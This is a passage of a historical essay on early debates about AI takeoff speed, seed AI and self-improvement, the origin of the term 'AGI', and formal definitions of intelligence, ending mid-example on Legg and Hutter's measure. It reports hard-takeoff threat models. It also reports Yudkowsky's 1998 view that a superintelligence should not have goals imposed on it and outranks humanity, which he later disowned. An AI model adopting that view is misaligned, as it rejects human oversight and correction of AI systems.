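Yudkowsky was willing to defend a very fast takeoff in detail. When Hanson complained that Vinge wasn't there to support his claims, Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy and that he could support them in Vinge's place. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent Vinge's, but the two argued anyway, and theirs was the most substantial exchange of the fortnight.

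Hanson drew three lessons from how people have made themselves more capable. First, smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they have already made the easy ones. Second, growth is social, with whole economies improving together rather than single creatures improving themselves. Third, big, easy wins are rare, and most growth comes from many small improvements. He thought attempts to write AI programs taught the same lessons, so he questioned why an isolated seed AI would find a long stream of big, easy wins in its own design.

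On 8 September Yudkowsky answered that such comparisons were useless. Evolution shapes human brains, but a seed AI improves itself, and nothing in nature does that. He claimed that a seed AI would develop in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". If each gain in intelligence makes the AI efficient enough to produce the next, it improves rapidly until it meets a problem it can't solve. If not, it stops until its programmers improve it or give it more computing power. Slow, steady progress would require an unlikely balance between the two.

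He placed the first bottleneck somewhere below human intelligence, after the AI had optimised its own code. Following Lenat's work on EURISKO, he guessed that the key to getting past it was the ability to take on new domains, and that this required a talent for designing architectures. He expected a long period of adding computers and adjusting the code before the big breakthrough. He admitted that he was guessing, and called his argument "far too rational to be certain".

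A small difference in the ratio of each gain to the one before does separate growth that levels off from growth that runs away. If each gain is nine-tenths the size of the one before, the total never exceeds ten times the first gain. If each is a tenth larger than the one before, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times the size of the first. But this calculation leaves out how long each step takes, and a reaction that sustains itself can still be slow if each step takes a year. The ratio also may not stay the same. Hanson argued that it would fall as the AI used up the easy wins. Yudkowsky needed a reason to think it would stay above one for a long time, and his reason was confidence in his own design.

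Yudkowsky also failed to avoid analogies. In the same post he appealed to the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, and to long periods of stability in evolution followed by sudden leaps. He described the history of AI as a few big wins in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". Hanson responded on 17 September by listing ten or so processes, including the evolution of the biosphere, economic growth, animal learning, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and progress in AI research, and asking which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. If he accepted none, Hanson wanted to know what the theory was, who else used it, and what evidence could support it.

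Yudkowsky had already said that the debate had to be about how a specific AI would work, because "battling analogies" could never settle anything. When Hanson pressed him to state his theory concisely, he hypothesized that a mind about five times as capable as a human would move very quickly to nanotechnology, and from there to billions of times human intelligence. He said that understanding the reasons for believing this required technical knowledge. Hanson replied that his technical background was sufficient, that he had skimmed many of Yudkowsky's web pages, and that terms such as "rapidly", "short time" and "self-sustaining" needed definitions. He also asked what "a billion times a human's raw power" meant, since machines were already that much faster at arithmetic, and suggested measuring intelligence by the income it could earn.

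Hanson was right that the burden of proof falls on anyone who says no past case is relevant. Such a person needs a theory that others can examine, and Yudkowsky had only a design document for a system nobody had built. But in every process on Hanson's list, the basic design of the minds involved stayed nearly the same or changed only as slowly as evolution allows. These cases are good evidence that improvements get harder to find, but they can't show how fast a mind would find them while improving its own design. The only example of that either man had was Lenat's EURISKO, which had stalled.

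On 18 September, Yudkowsky described the stalemate in a parody of the King James Bible, in which each man sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. Vinge, a mathematician, finds it unknowable, while Hanson, an economist, finds that it will "proceed at a rapid but knowable pace". Yudkowsky mocks himself too. Each man trusts his own field above all others, and they are still debating in the last verse.

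### Yudkowsky's forecasts

Yudkowsky was also more specific than anyone else about what he expected:

- Coding a seed AI would usually take less than a year in the final stage before the singularity. The AI could be far below human level when it took off, and the whole process could last a fraction of a second.
- Given a computer as powerful as a human brain and help on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, he thought that he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.
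- With much less computing power, perhaps a substantial fraction of the internet of 1998, the work might take ten years.
- "Singularity 2005", which he had printed on T-shirts, was a target date and not a prediction. His actual guess was the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030.

Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996", because existing resources were enough. Looking back, he would have given a 5 per cent chance of a singularity when Lenat ran EURISKO. He expected AI to lead to a singularity before improvements to human brains could. Enhancing people, he argued, was a slow two-stage cycle in which technology improves intelligence and intelligence then improves the technology. The surgical methods he had in mind would have to begin in infancy.

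In his commentary he also declared his first loyalty to the singularity rather than to humanity. He thought a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what is good, and that trying to impose goals on it would be dangerous. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this but distrusted the feeling. He remarked that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either claim was true.

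The target date passed without a seed AI. The other forecasts are harder to judge because they assumed a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which Yudkowsky never got. He later abandoned the outlook behind them, and his website now describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". In January 2026 he met More and Sandberg online to debate AI again. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) introduced him as a former evangelist for superintelligence who had radically changed his mind.

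### Who coined "hard takeoff"

Vinge seems to have coined the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff". The earliest known uses come from the exchange that Hanson put on the web just before the open discussion. When Hanson described Vinge's views in his commentary, he put the phrases "soft take-off" and "about a century" in quotation marks, which suggests that Vinge had already used them in a talk or an interview. Vinge used both terms in his replies, which were available by 7 September 1998. He wrote of the danger of a hard takeoff during an arms race, and said that Moravec had a soft-takeoff scenario. He defined neither term, so he probably expected some readers to know them.

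Other people on the list did not yet talk this way. Clemmensen and Sandberg had been arguing about the spike and the swell four months earlier. Yudkowsky wrote on 12 September that human enhancement had "a relatively long takeoff time", but a few days later he contrasted a "Strong" singularity with a "Soft" one. Vinge's message of 16 September presented the two takeoffs as the main alternatives. Someone may have used the phrases earlier, when the list was private.

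The meaning of "soft takeoff" has changed a lot. In 1998 Hanson described Vinge's soft takeoff as taking about a century. Vinge himself put it at decades or more in his 2003 comments on the essay, and in slides for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he defined it as taking years, perhaps with people disagreeing about exactly when it began and ended. A ten-year transition is soft by that 2005 definition, although it is ten times as fast as the one Hanson described. Vinge's hard takeoff changed less. In a 2008 interview, which Orban republished in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he spoke of "what I call a hard take-off", lasting about a hundred hours. He found it very scary, and said that most of his friends thought it terribly unlikely.

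Later writers have often credited Yudkowsky. Shapiro wrote in his newsletter, in *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, that Yudkowsky coined "fast takeoff". Whoever first used that phrase, Vinge published the distinction and the older pair of terms in 1998. The forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* is more careful and cites a Yudkowsky post only for a description of the traditional hard takeoff position. The confusion is understandable because Yudkowsky did more than anyone to develop that position, especially when he and Hanson argued about it again in 2008.

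In November 1996 Yudkowsky proposed writing a form letter to introduce outsiders to the idea of the singularity, and Finney replied that Vinge had invented the term in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Vinge's *Omni* piece had in fact come before the novel, and in 1998 Vinge himself credited von Neumann. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted the discussion in *The Transhumanist Reader*, but Yudkowsky is not among the eight authors a library catalogue lists for the chapter.

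## The SL4 mailing list argues over self-programming AI, 2000–2006

When Yudkowsky argued with Hanson in 1998, he based his case for a very fast takeoff on his own design for a machine that nobody had built. Over the next four years he wrote out the theory at length. Goertzel, who was building his own AI, argued with him about it on SL4 and thought Yudkowsky had the order of events backwards.

### What a seed AI has to understand

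In November 1999 Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. He expected the AI to keep redesigning itself until it ran out of hardware or became clever enough to create nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky's first plan for building a seed AI, *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), relied on volunteers. He argued that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he wanted an open-source effort with a whole industry around it. The early products would be modest, such as a debugger that understood programs well enough to help fix them. He considered Lenat's EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI. After the Singularity Institute began in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete, because his theory of seed AI had improved and a private team might manage with fewer resources.

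In May 2000 Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a version of the theory, by writing "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." This version gave the AI a sense for code that people lack. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, who has to work out by slow reasoning what a sighted person would simply see. A seed AI would have a "codic cortex", which Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, meant as an exact analogy to the brain's visual cortex. The codic cortex would pick out small features of a program and then the larger features they make up, while other parts of the mind would do the designing.

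He developed the theory further in a 2001 web document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, and in a long paper the next year. The paper describes a mind with five levels, each built on the one below:

- Code, which does the job that neurons do in people.
- Sensory modalities, which perceive some kind of thing, such as billiard balls in a simulated world or the structure of a program.
- Concepts, such as "red" or "three", which the AI learns from what it perceives.
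- Thoughts, which combine concepts roughly as sentences combine words.
- Deliberation, in which one thought leads to another until the AI has explained something or made a plan.

Yudkowsky believed earlier researchers had tried to program the upper levels without the lower ones. He borrowed McDermott's complaint that naming a symbol "hamburger" gives a program no knowledge of hamburgers, and that the symbol might as well be called G0025.

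The AI also has to understand itself, and Yudkowsky divided this understanding into four stages. At the first stage it can change a piece of code without changing what the code computes, as an optimising compiler does to make a program run faster. At the second it knows what the code is for, so it can see that two different ways of storing a list do the same job. At the third it can connect an algorithm to some simple measure of mental usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind. At the fourth it can connect a general idea of intelligence to the thinking it observes in itself, and that thinking to its own code and stored data. Only then could it invent a new mental process that makes the whole mind smarter. He thought the AI of 2002 could not reach even the second stage by itself.

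### Why it could start below human level

Yudkowsky thought people would have to build most of a mind before it could improve itself, because a program with no intelligence has none to apply to its own design. In February 2002 he guessed that 80 per cent of the work on a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into self-improvement and 10 per cent into making it "Friendly", his word for an AI that helps people and doesn't harm them.

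He did think that the AI could start improving on its programmers' work well before it equalled them. Optimising compilers had already replaced people for most low-level coding. A good programmer could still beat a compiler on a short stretch of code, but the compiler could work through the whole program without getting bored. An AI could do the same, and its chips could take billions of steps a second, against about 200 for a neuron. With a codic cortex as well, it might be an excellent programmer while still worse than people at most other things.

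The paper also argues that an AI is unlikely to stop at the human level. Humans are the first species clever enough to write about intelligence, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the level at which that became possible were also a limit. More hardware could also carry an AI past that level. Yudkowsky estimated that the prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold, relative to other primates, over five million years of human evolution. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in under four years, and a project with an impressive result could raise the money to buy hundreds of times more.

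This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling at the human level, but a weaker one against AI passing through that level slowly, because an AI that learns from people has much less to copy once it catches up with them.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Hanson had asked in 1998 why economies, cities and evolution were not a guide to how an AI would grow. Yudkowsky now had a more careful answer, which distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, a fixed process accumulates improvements that reinforce one another. Human knowledge has grown roughly exponentially this way because each discovery makes others easier, but the brains that make the discoveries have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, the improvements also improve the process that makes them, and he knew of no example of this in nature.

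A little algebra, which Yudkowsky did not use, makes the difference clearer. Let *K* be what has accumulated so far and *a* the ability of whatever is adding to it. Weak self-improvement is

dK/dt = aK

with *a* constant, which gives exponential growth. In strong self-improvement, *a* depends on *K*. Suppose that *a* simply equals *K*, measured so that a human programmer is 1 and time is in years. An AI that starts at 0.01 takes 90 years to reach 0.1, another 9 years to reach 1, and about 11 months to reach 10.

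Yudkowsky likewise concluded that nobody could assume a seed AI's growth would be at least exponential early on, or at most exponential later. At first, human programmers would do nearly all the work, and the AI's own contribution might be too small to matter.

But the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement does not show how strongly *a* responds to *K*. If Good's unstated premise fails and design gets harder faster than the designer improves, growth is slower than exponential even though the AI is rewriting itself. Yudkowsky called this the ladder question, meaning whether an AI on each rung can find enough improvements to reach the next one. He admitted in the 2002 paper that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would then go. A year earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had called an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely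 scenario, which is a more definite judgement than the distinction supports.

Goertzel had a classification of his own, based on how deep the changes go. In February 2002 Yudkowsky matched it to his on SL4:

| Goertzel's grade | What the system can change | Yudkowsky's term |
|---|---|---|
| Like a human brain | Its high-level methods of learning and ways of representing knowledge, while the low-level mechanisms stay fixed | Weak |
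| Like an "uber-brain" | Some low-level mechanisms too, as if a brain could add new neurotransmitters | Strong |
| Like a brain rebuilt from its molecules up | Everything, including what takes the place of neurons | Strong |

Goertzel said he might work out a mathematical version, perhaps the following month. Christian Szegedy, who posted from the University of Bonn, doubted that he could. Almost any reasonably complex computing system can imitate any other, so the three grades could differ only in efficiency. To show a difference, Goertzel would have to choose some tasks, define a measure of efficiency and prove that one grade must be slower than another. Such proofs are extremely hard, and Szegedy thought he would have heard the excitement among complexity theorists if anyone had found one.

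Szegedy was right about the mathematics, but efficiency matters in an argument about speed. A system gains nothing if it can imitate a better design only by running a million times slower. Later writers kept trying to classify self-improving programs. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the types and the limits that the theory of computation places on them.

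### Milestones and doubters

Yudkowsky's milestones for a seed AI began very low. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to SL4 that August, described an AI in a simulated world of billiard balls. The programmers write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand and get it working. Then they delete it and see whether the AI can form it again. Much later the AI has to form the concept of number. He guessed that it could learn tic-tac-toe somewhere in between. The whole project had three stages:

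1. People build general intelligence, while the program modifies itself unintelligently in the background, as EURISKO did.
2. The AI uses its intelligence to redesign itself and rewrites itself in machine code.
3. People teach it, or give it more hardware, until its design skills reach the human level and it goes on to the singularity.

The message also defined a "hard takeoff" as one in which the AI has begun to climb a curve of self-improvement that needs no significant further human help and doesn't stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. This definition had no time limit, so an unaided climb lasting twenty years would be hard. Two months earlier, *Creating Friendly AI* gave durations of weeks or hours for a hard takeoff to reach superintelligence, and months or years for a slow one to get beyond the human level. A three-month takeoff could therefore be slow in that document,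 although it is hard by LessWrong's later definition.

Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff would probably begin once the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but was still well short of human ability. For safety, he wanted programmers to assume it might begin in the first or second stage. He believed he knew how to build enough for a takeoff, but not how much of it was necessary, so he couldn't rule out a takeoff before the list was complete.

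Outsiders had very little to check in the meantime, so years of progress could look much like failure. When someone on the Extropians list asked in January 2002 what came between existing tools and a crude general intelligence, Yudkowsky replied that the crude general intelligence was itself the intermediate step, if "crude" meant that its modules communicated but the system did nothing interesting.

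Eugene Leitl, a regular on both lists, expected attempts to code AI by hand to fail. In September 1999 he wrote that AI coded by people "will never become relevant". He gave his reasons on SL4 in February 2002, in remarks that Samantha Atkins quoted and answered. He argued that there is a limit to how complex a system one person can build, and that a team's limit is not dramatically higher. Because general intelligence is not a property of simple systems, he argued, engineers who write it out explicitly will fall short. He also asked why anyone should expect to do better than Lenat.

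Atkins replied that good architects get past the limit by dividing a system into parts that are each simple enough to understand. She added that people needed to write only the seed, which would grow into something more complex. But she conceded that even human experts had no well-developed method for deliberately improving software. She thought most programs could be made ten times better without much specialised knowledge, but nobody improved them for fear of breaking them.

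Leitl preferred to let AI evolve. In May 2000 he pointed to experiments in which simulated evolution had produced electronic circuits more compact than a human designer's, but admitted that the method had not yet worked on very complex tasks. Brian Atkins wrote in October 2000 that the Singularity Institute had no plans to use evolutionary programming, and Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that evolving a population of AIs would make it much harder to give them good goals.

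Leitl's prediction has held up well, since the systems that eventually became capable were trained neural networks. But training usually adjusts one network step by step to reduce its errors, which is quite different from the Darwinian competition he had in mind.

Perry Metzger made a different objection in January 2004, in a thread about whether Darwinian pressures would affect a superintelligence. Another member had argued that intelligence improves designs far faster than natural selection does. Metzger replied that companies and investment strategies evolve without genes, and that competition for limited resources would continue to shape whatever intelligence designed. That is reasonable to expect if there are many competitors, but in Yudkowsky's default scenario, one AI became superintelligent before it had any rivals. His underlying disagreement with Metzger was therefore about whether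 the takeoff would be local.

### Language first or code first

Goertzel agreed with Yudkowsky that a seed AI was possible. From 1997 to 2000 he had led an attempt to build a general AI at the company Webmind. Goertzel (2001) reported in *The Webmind AI Engine* that the team had turned an incomplete mathematical design into a detailed one and written much of the code. By 2002 he was working on its successor, Novamente.

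Goertzel was cautious about letting Novamente modify itself. In the first experiments, it would leave its main C++ code alone and rewrite only "schema", the small programs that controlled its thinking. His team had created a language for schema called Sasha, after their late collaborator Sasha Chislenko, who had warned in 1998 that faster hardware might produce only very fast insects. Schema would run about a hundred times slower than C++ at first, and about ten times slower in a planned second version. Leitl objected that a system trying to improve itself needs more computing power, not less. Goertzel thought the slowdown was worth accepting to keep the system simple enough to manage.

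Goertzel also expected a slower takeoff. In October 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that rises gradually beyond human intelligence while still working within the human economy. Yudkowsky hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to get him to agree that the design should be safe even if the rise was very fast.

In June 2002, Goertzel and Yudkowsky narrowed their disagreement in an SL4 thread called "How hard a Singularity?" On 23 June, Goertzel argued that an AI would understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite its own code. He expected it to pick up people's habits of thought by solving problems with them. Yudkowsky asked what algorithm would allow it to do so, and predicted that nothing would happen if Goertzel didn't know in advance how this would work.

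Goertzel answered that Novamente had a general mechanism for learning procedures, and gave mathematical proof as an example. Textbooks say very little about how to find a proof. Students learn by reading other people's proofs, asking questions and noticing which strategies tend to work on which problems. Programmers learn in much the same way. Someone who never saw another person's code would have to reinvent everything and learn far more slowly.

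Yudkowsky thought code had to come first because it was close to the AI, whereas human language was "located in another galaxy". The AI could try thousands of changes to a program and see what each one did, but language referred to an outside world it had barely encountered. With code, the AI could also find its own solutions and think in its own concepts, instead of struggling with concepts suited to human senses.

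Goertzel replied that code is near but difficult, which is why most people can't program. Talking, he said, requires broad knowledge but mostly simple reasoning. As an example, he gave a sentence about every man having a dog whom every girl likes to call by a special pet name. Nobody talks like that, he said, but programmers write such structures all the time. He required only that the AI communicate acceptably and ask sensible questions about things it didn't know, not that it imitate a person perfectly.

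Goertzel judged difficulty by how complicated the reasoning is, and Yudkowsky by how quickly a learner can find out whether it was right. Each had identified a real advantage, but neither had a working system that could show which mattered more.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky did agree on how Yudkowsky's approach would affect a takeoff. Goertzel wrote that the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller if that approach succeeded first, and Yudkowsky replied, "Quite."

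| | Goertzel's order | Yudkowsky's order |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI masters first | Human language and habits of reasoning | Its own code |
| When it can talk with people as an equal | It still can't do much to redesign itself | It is already redesigning itself |
| Gap between human level and superintelligence | Longer | Shorter |
| Milestone to watch for | People can teach it by talking and working with it | Its changes to itself make it better at making changes |

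In Goertzel's order, people would have time to study a machine about as intelligent as themselves and learn its goals. In Yudkowsky's, they might never get that chance, because the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* says that under a hard takeoff, AIs of roughly human ability would exist "very briefly, if at all".

Goertzel added that he thought Yudkowsky's approach was very unlikely to produce a seed AI in the foreseeable future, but that he would be happy to be proved wrong.

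Developers have since trained language models to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal of code, and the models learned both skills from it. They learned to program largely by reading other people's programs, as Goertzel had expected. He was also closer to right about the order of events, since machines could hold good conversations well before anyone could leave them to redesign themselves. As late as December 2025, Weston and Foerster wrote in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that fully achieving self-improvement might take time, and recommended that people and AIs do the research together.

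Yudkowsky was right that code allows quick experiments. Developers now improve models by having them write programs, running the programs and rewarding the ones that work. But his claim that an AI is close to its own code doesn't fit language models. Their abilities are in billions of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret. A model has no special access to these numbers, and it reads program code as text, just as it reads English. It can therefore be an excellent programmer without the understanding of its own thinking that Yudkowsky's fourth stage requires.

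Goertzel's order gives a reason to expect a pause near the human level, but no indication of how long the pause will last.

### Conversation as a test

Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky used the Turing test as his milestone. Goertzel thought that an AI would seem alien in conversation until well after it had equalled people, because imitating another kind of mind is harder than being intelligent in one's own way. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky used conversation to identify an "infrahuman" AI, which has a humanlike kind of mind but far less ability. His test was whether people who talk to it recognise that it has a mind. That test is easy to pass, since ELIZA had persuaded some of its users that it understood them by matching words against a list of keywords.

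On the Extropians list in May 2002, Broderick objected that passing the Turing test doesn't establish anything about how a machine thinks. This matters for takeoff because whether a machine can improve itself depends on how it works inside. In January of that year, another member had called the test "for babies" and warned that some of the friendly people on the list might be programs. Someone replied that it usually wouldn't matter if they were, any more than it mattered that subscribers couldn't see each other's skin colour.

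### The dates they gave

*The Plan to Singularity* set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005. Yudkowsky said this was not the most likely date. He chose it because he feared that nanotechnological weapons might destroy humanity first, and he wrote that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on being able to wait until 2020. Both dates passed without a seed AI or the weapons he feared.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave later dates. In an online chat with Vinge, he predicted superhuman AI in 2029 but put the singularity in 2040, when change would outrun what people can understand. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, found this bizarre. He had once asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology, and Kurzweil had replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that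 Kurzweil meant only ordinary progress, in which industry produces superhuman minds and then carries on at the same pace.

Kurzweil's answer is less strange than Yudkowsky made it sound, because it would be right if each doubling of computer power took twice as much thought as the last. But the eleven-year gap between superhuman AI and the singularity depends on the extra difficulty cancelling the extra speed almost exactly, and Kurzweil gave no reason why it should in the exchanges that Yudkowsky reported.

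In a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", Goertzel said that a positive singularity could be ten years away if people really tried. By early 2007 he was more careful. In *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, Goertzel (2007) said that it was much easier to predict what would happen than when, and noted that Microsoft couldn't even tell how long the next version of Windows would take. But he still kept to his ten-year timeline at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where he told the audience that he had seven years left, according to a reporter for the magazine The New Atlantis (2009).

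## Defining artificial general intelligence, 1997–2012

Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued on SL4 about what a general AI would learn first without agreeing on how to recognise one. The term "artificial general intelligence" was only just coming into use.

### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned of an arms race between states whose factories could run without workers. He thought that people, rather than materials or technology, had limited weapons development during the Cold War, because workers get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A general replacement for the human brain would remove those limits.

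Gubrud defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble brains or be conscious. He expected them to develop in unexpected forms and bypass human equivalence, and he linked their ability to improve themselves with Vinge's singularity.

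The people who made the term famous came up with it independently of Gubrud. In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI designs and needed a less controversial title than their provisional one, "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the term but preferred it to the alternatives. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

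One alternative was "strong AI", which Kurzweil used. Goertzel thought it rude to imply that everyone else's AI was weak, especially Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle had already used the term for a philosophical claim about whether programs can have minds.

The new name was a response to a complaint about the direction of the field. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that he has kept up to date, the Temple University computer scientist Pei Wang writes that AI began with the goal of building thinking machines. In the 1970s and 1980s, he says, most researchers turned to special-purpose systems, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. Many who adopted the term "AGI" used it to mean what "AI" had originally meant, adding "general" to distinguish it from the narrow work that "AI" had come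 to mean.

Goertzel admitted that the name explained little, since no real system is completely general and nobody has a completely clear idea of what intelligence is. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary "Kludge AI", made by combining the best narrow programs. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few, and the same could be said of many people. But the Kludge AI might be unable to handle an unfamiliar problem or apply what it had learned in one field to another. A good criterion for AGI would have to exclude the Kludge AI without excluding people.

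### Adapting with too little knowledge

In 1995, Wang had defined intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when a system faces questions it can't settle from experience, and resources are insufficient when it has to answer before it can consider everything relevant. A machine with all the facts and unlimited time would only have to calculate. The definition excludes both a kludge of finished programs, however much it can do, and Block's imaginary table of stored conversations, because neither adapts.

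A spam filter adapts with limited computing power and incomplete information, but nobody would call it a general intelligence. Wang and Goertzel addressed this in 2007 by writing that an AGI has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", which excludes a spam filter because it can only learn to sort mail.

This answer depends on potential, which is hard to observe. A new system with the right design might fail every exam, as a baby would, and a kludge might pass them all. Wang reports that critics find the approach behind NARS, his AI system, vague and unintuitive. His definition is more useful for deciding what to build than for telling whether AGI has arrived.

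### Surprising the designer

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci thought that Turing's game encouraged trickery, because programmers could succeed by fooling people. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), they proposed a test based on Ada Lovelace's view that machines originate nothing. A machine passes if its human designer cannot explain how it produced an output. Outputs caused by hardware faults don't count, nor do those the designer engineered the machine to produce.

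The Lovelace test rules out ELIZA because its programmer understood how it worked. But a narrow program can pass just by being hard to understand. Someone who trains a neural network to read handwriting may be unable to explain why it read a particular smudge as a 7. The result also depends as much on the designer as on the machine, since a system that fails because a careful engineer understands it may pass if a careless one builds it.

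A defender could reply that the network's designer has an explanation, because she knows what examples she used and how training adjusted the network. But if that counts as an explanation, it is hard to see how any trained machine could pass, however creative. Turing had answered Lovelace by arguing that a learning machine's teacher may not know how it works, but he did not suggest that this ignorance was a sign of the machine's intelligence.

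### Compressing text

In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test with a measurement of how well a program compresses text. The program that predicts the text best produces the smallest file, because a program that assigns the next character a probability *p* can store that character in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A character assigned a probability of 50 per cent takes one bit, and a character assigned a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

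A compression test gives a score instead of a pass or a fail. In *Universal Intelligence*, which surveys rival tests and proposes a definition, Legg and Hutter (2007) reported that the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character. People, who can use their knowledge of the world and follow an argument, would need only about 1 bit. In 2006, Marcus Hutter started a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. The extract would shrink to about 19 megabytes at 1.5 bits per character and to 12.5 megabytes at 1 bit.

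Mahoney's compression test is closely related to Turing's. A judge can identify a machine in conversation when it says something a person would be very unlikely to say. A program that could compress dialogue extremely well could predict which replies were likely, so it could also produce them.

Mahoney's argument holds only if a program compresses text extremely well. A compression score is an average over a whole text, and much of the saving comes from spelling, grammar and stock phrases. A program with an excellent memory for these might match the human average and still do badly on the few words that depend on understanding what the text argues. Mahoney's defenders can reply that such shortcuts eventually run out, so further savings have to come from the difficult words. That is a good reply, but it means that matching the human average is not enough.

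Legg and Hutter were also unsure that a good compressor would translate easily into a general-purpose AI. They pointed out that much of what a young child knows about dealing with the world would be little help in compressing an encyclopedia. The proposal still did well as a guide to research, since developers later built language models by training them to predict text.

### Universal intelligence

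Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and programs. They collected expert definitions and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward takes the place of instructions, because a tester can't assume that a machine understands language any more than a dog does. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward can be anything from winning at chess to guessing how a coin will land. An agent's universal intelligence is then

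Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
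- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some fixed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024.
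- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the fifth.

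Legg and Hutter accepted that the sensible choice sometimes fails. They imagined a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be saying yes every time, unaware that the stranger plans to shoot him if he does so again. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Averaging over many environments stops this kind of luck from counting as intelligence.

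*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Legg and Hutter's best defence is that any definition of this kind has to weight the environments somehow. This doesn't show that their weights are right, and the choice of weights can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

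### Two agents in two environments

A small example shows how the sum works. Two environments each offer a choice of two buttons. In round *k*, the first gives a reward of 2^(−k) if the agent presses a different button from the previous round, and the second gives the same reward if the agent presses the same button again. Neither gives a reward in the first round, so the maximum total reward in either is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 1/2.

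One agent, the alternator, always changes buttons. It earns a total of 1/2 in the first environment and nothing in the second. The other agent, the learner, presses at random in the first two rounds. If it earns a reward in the second round, it keeps changing or repeating buttons as it did in that round. Otherwise, it does the opposite from then on. It has an even chance of earning the second round's reward of 1/4, and it earns every reward after that, so its expected total is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 in either environment.

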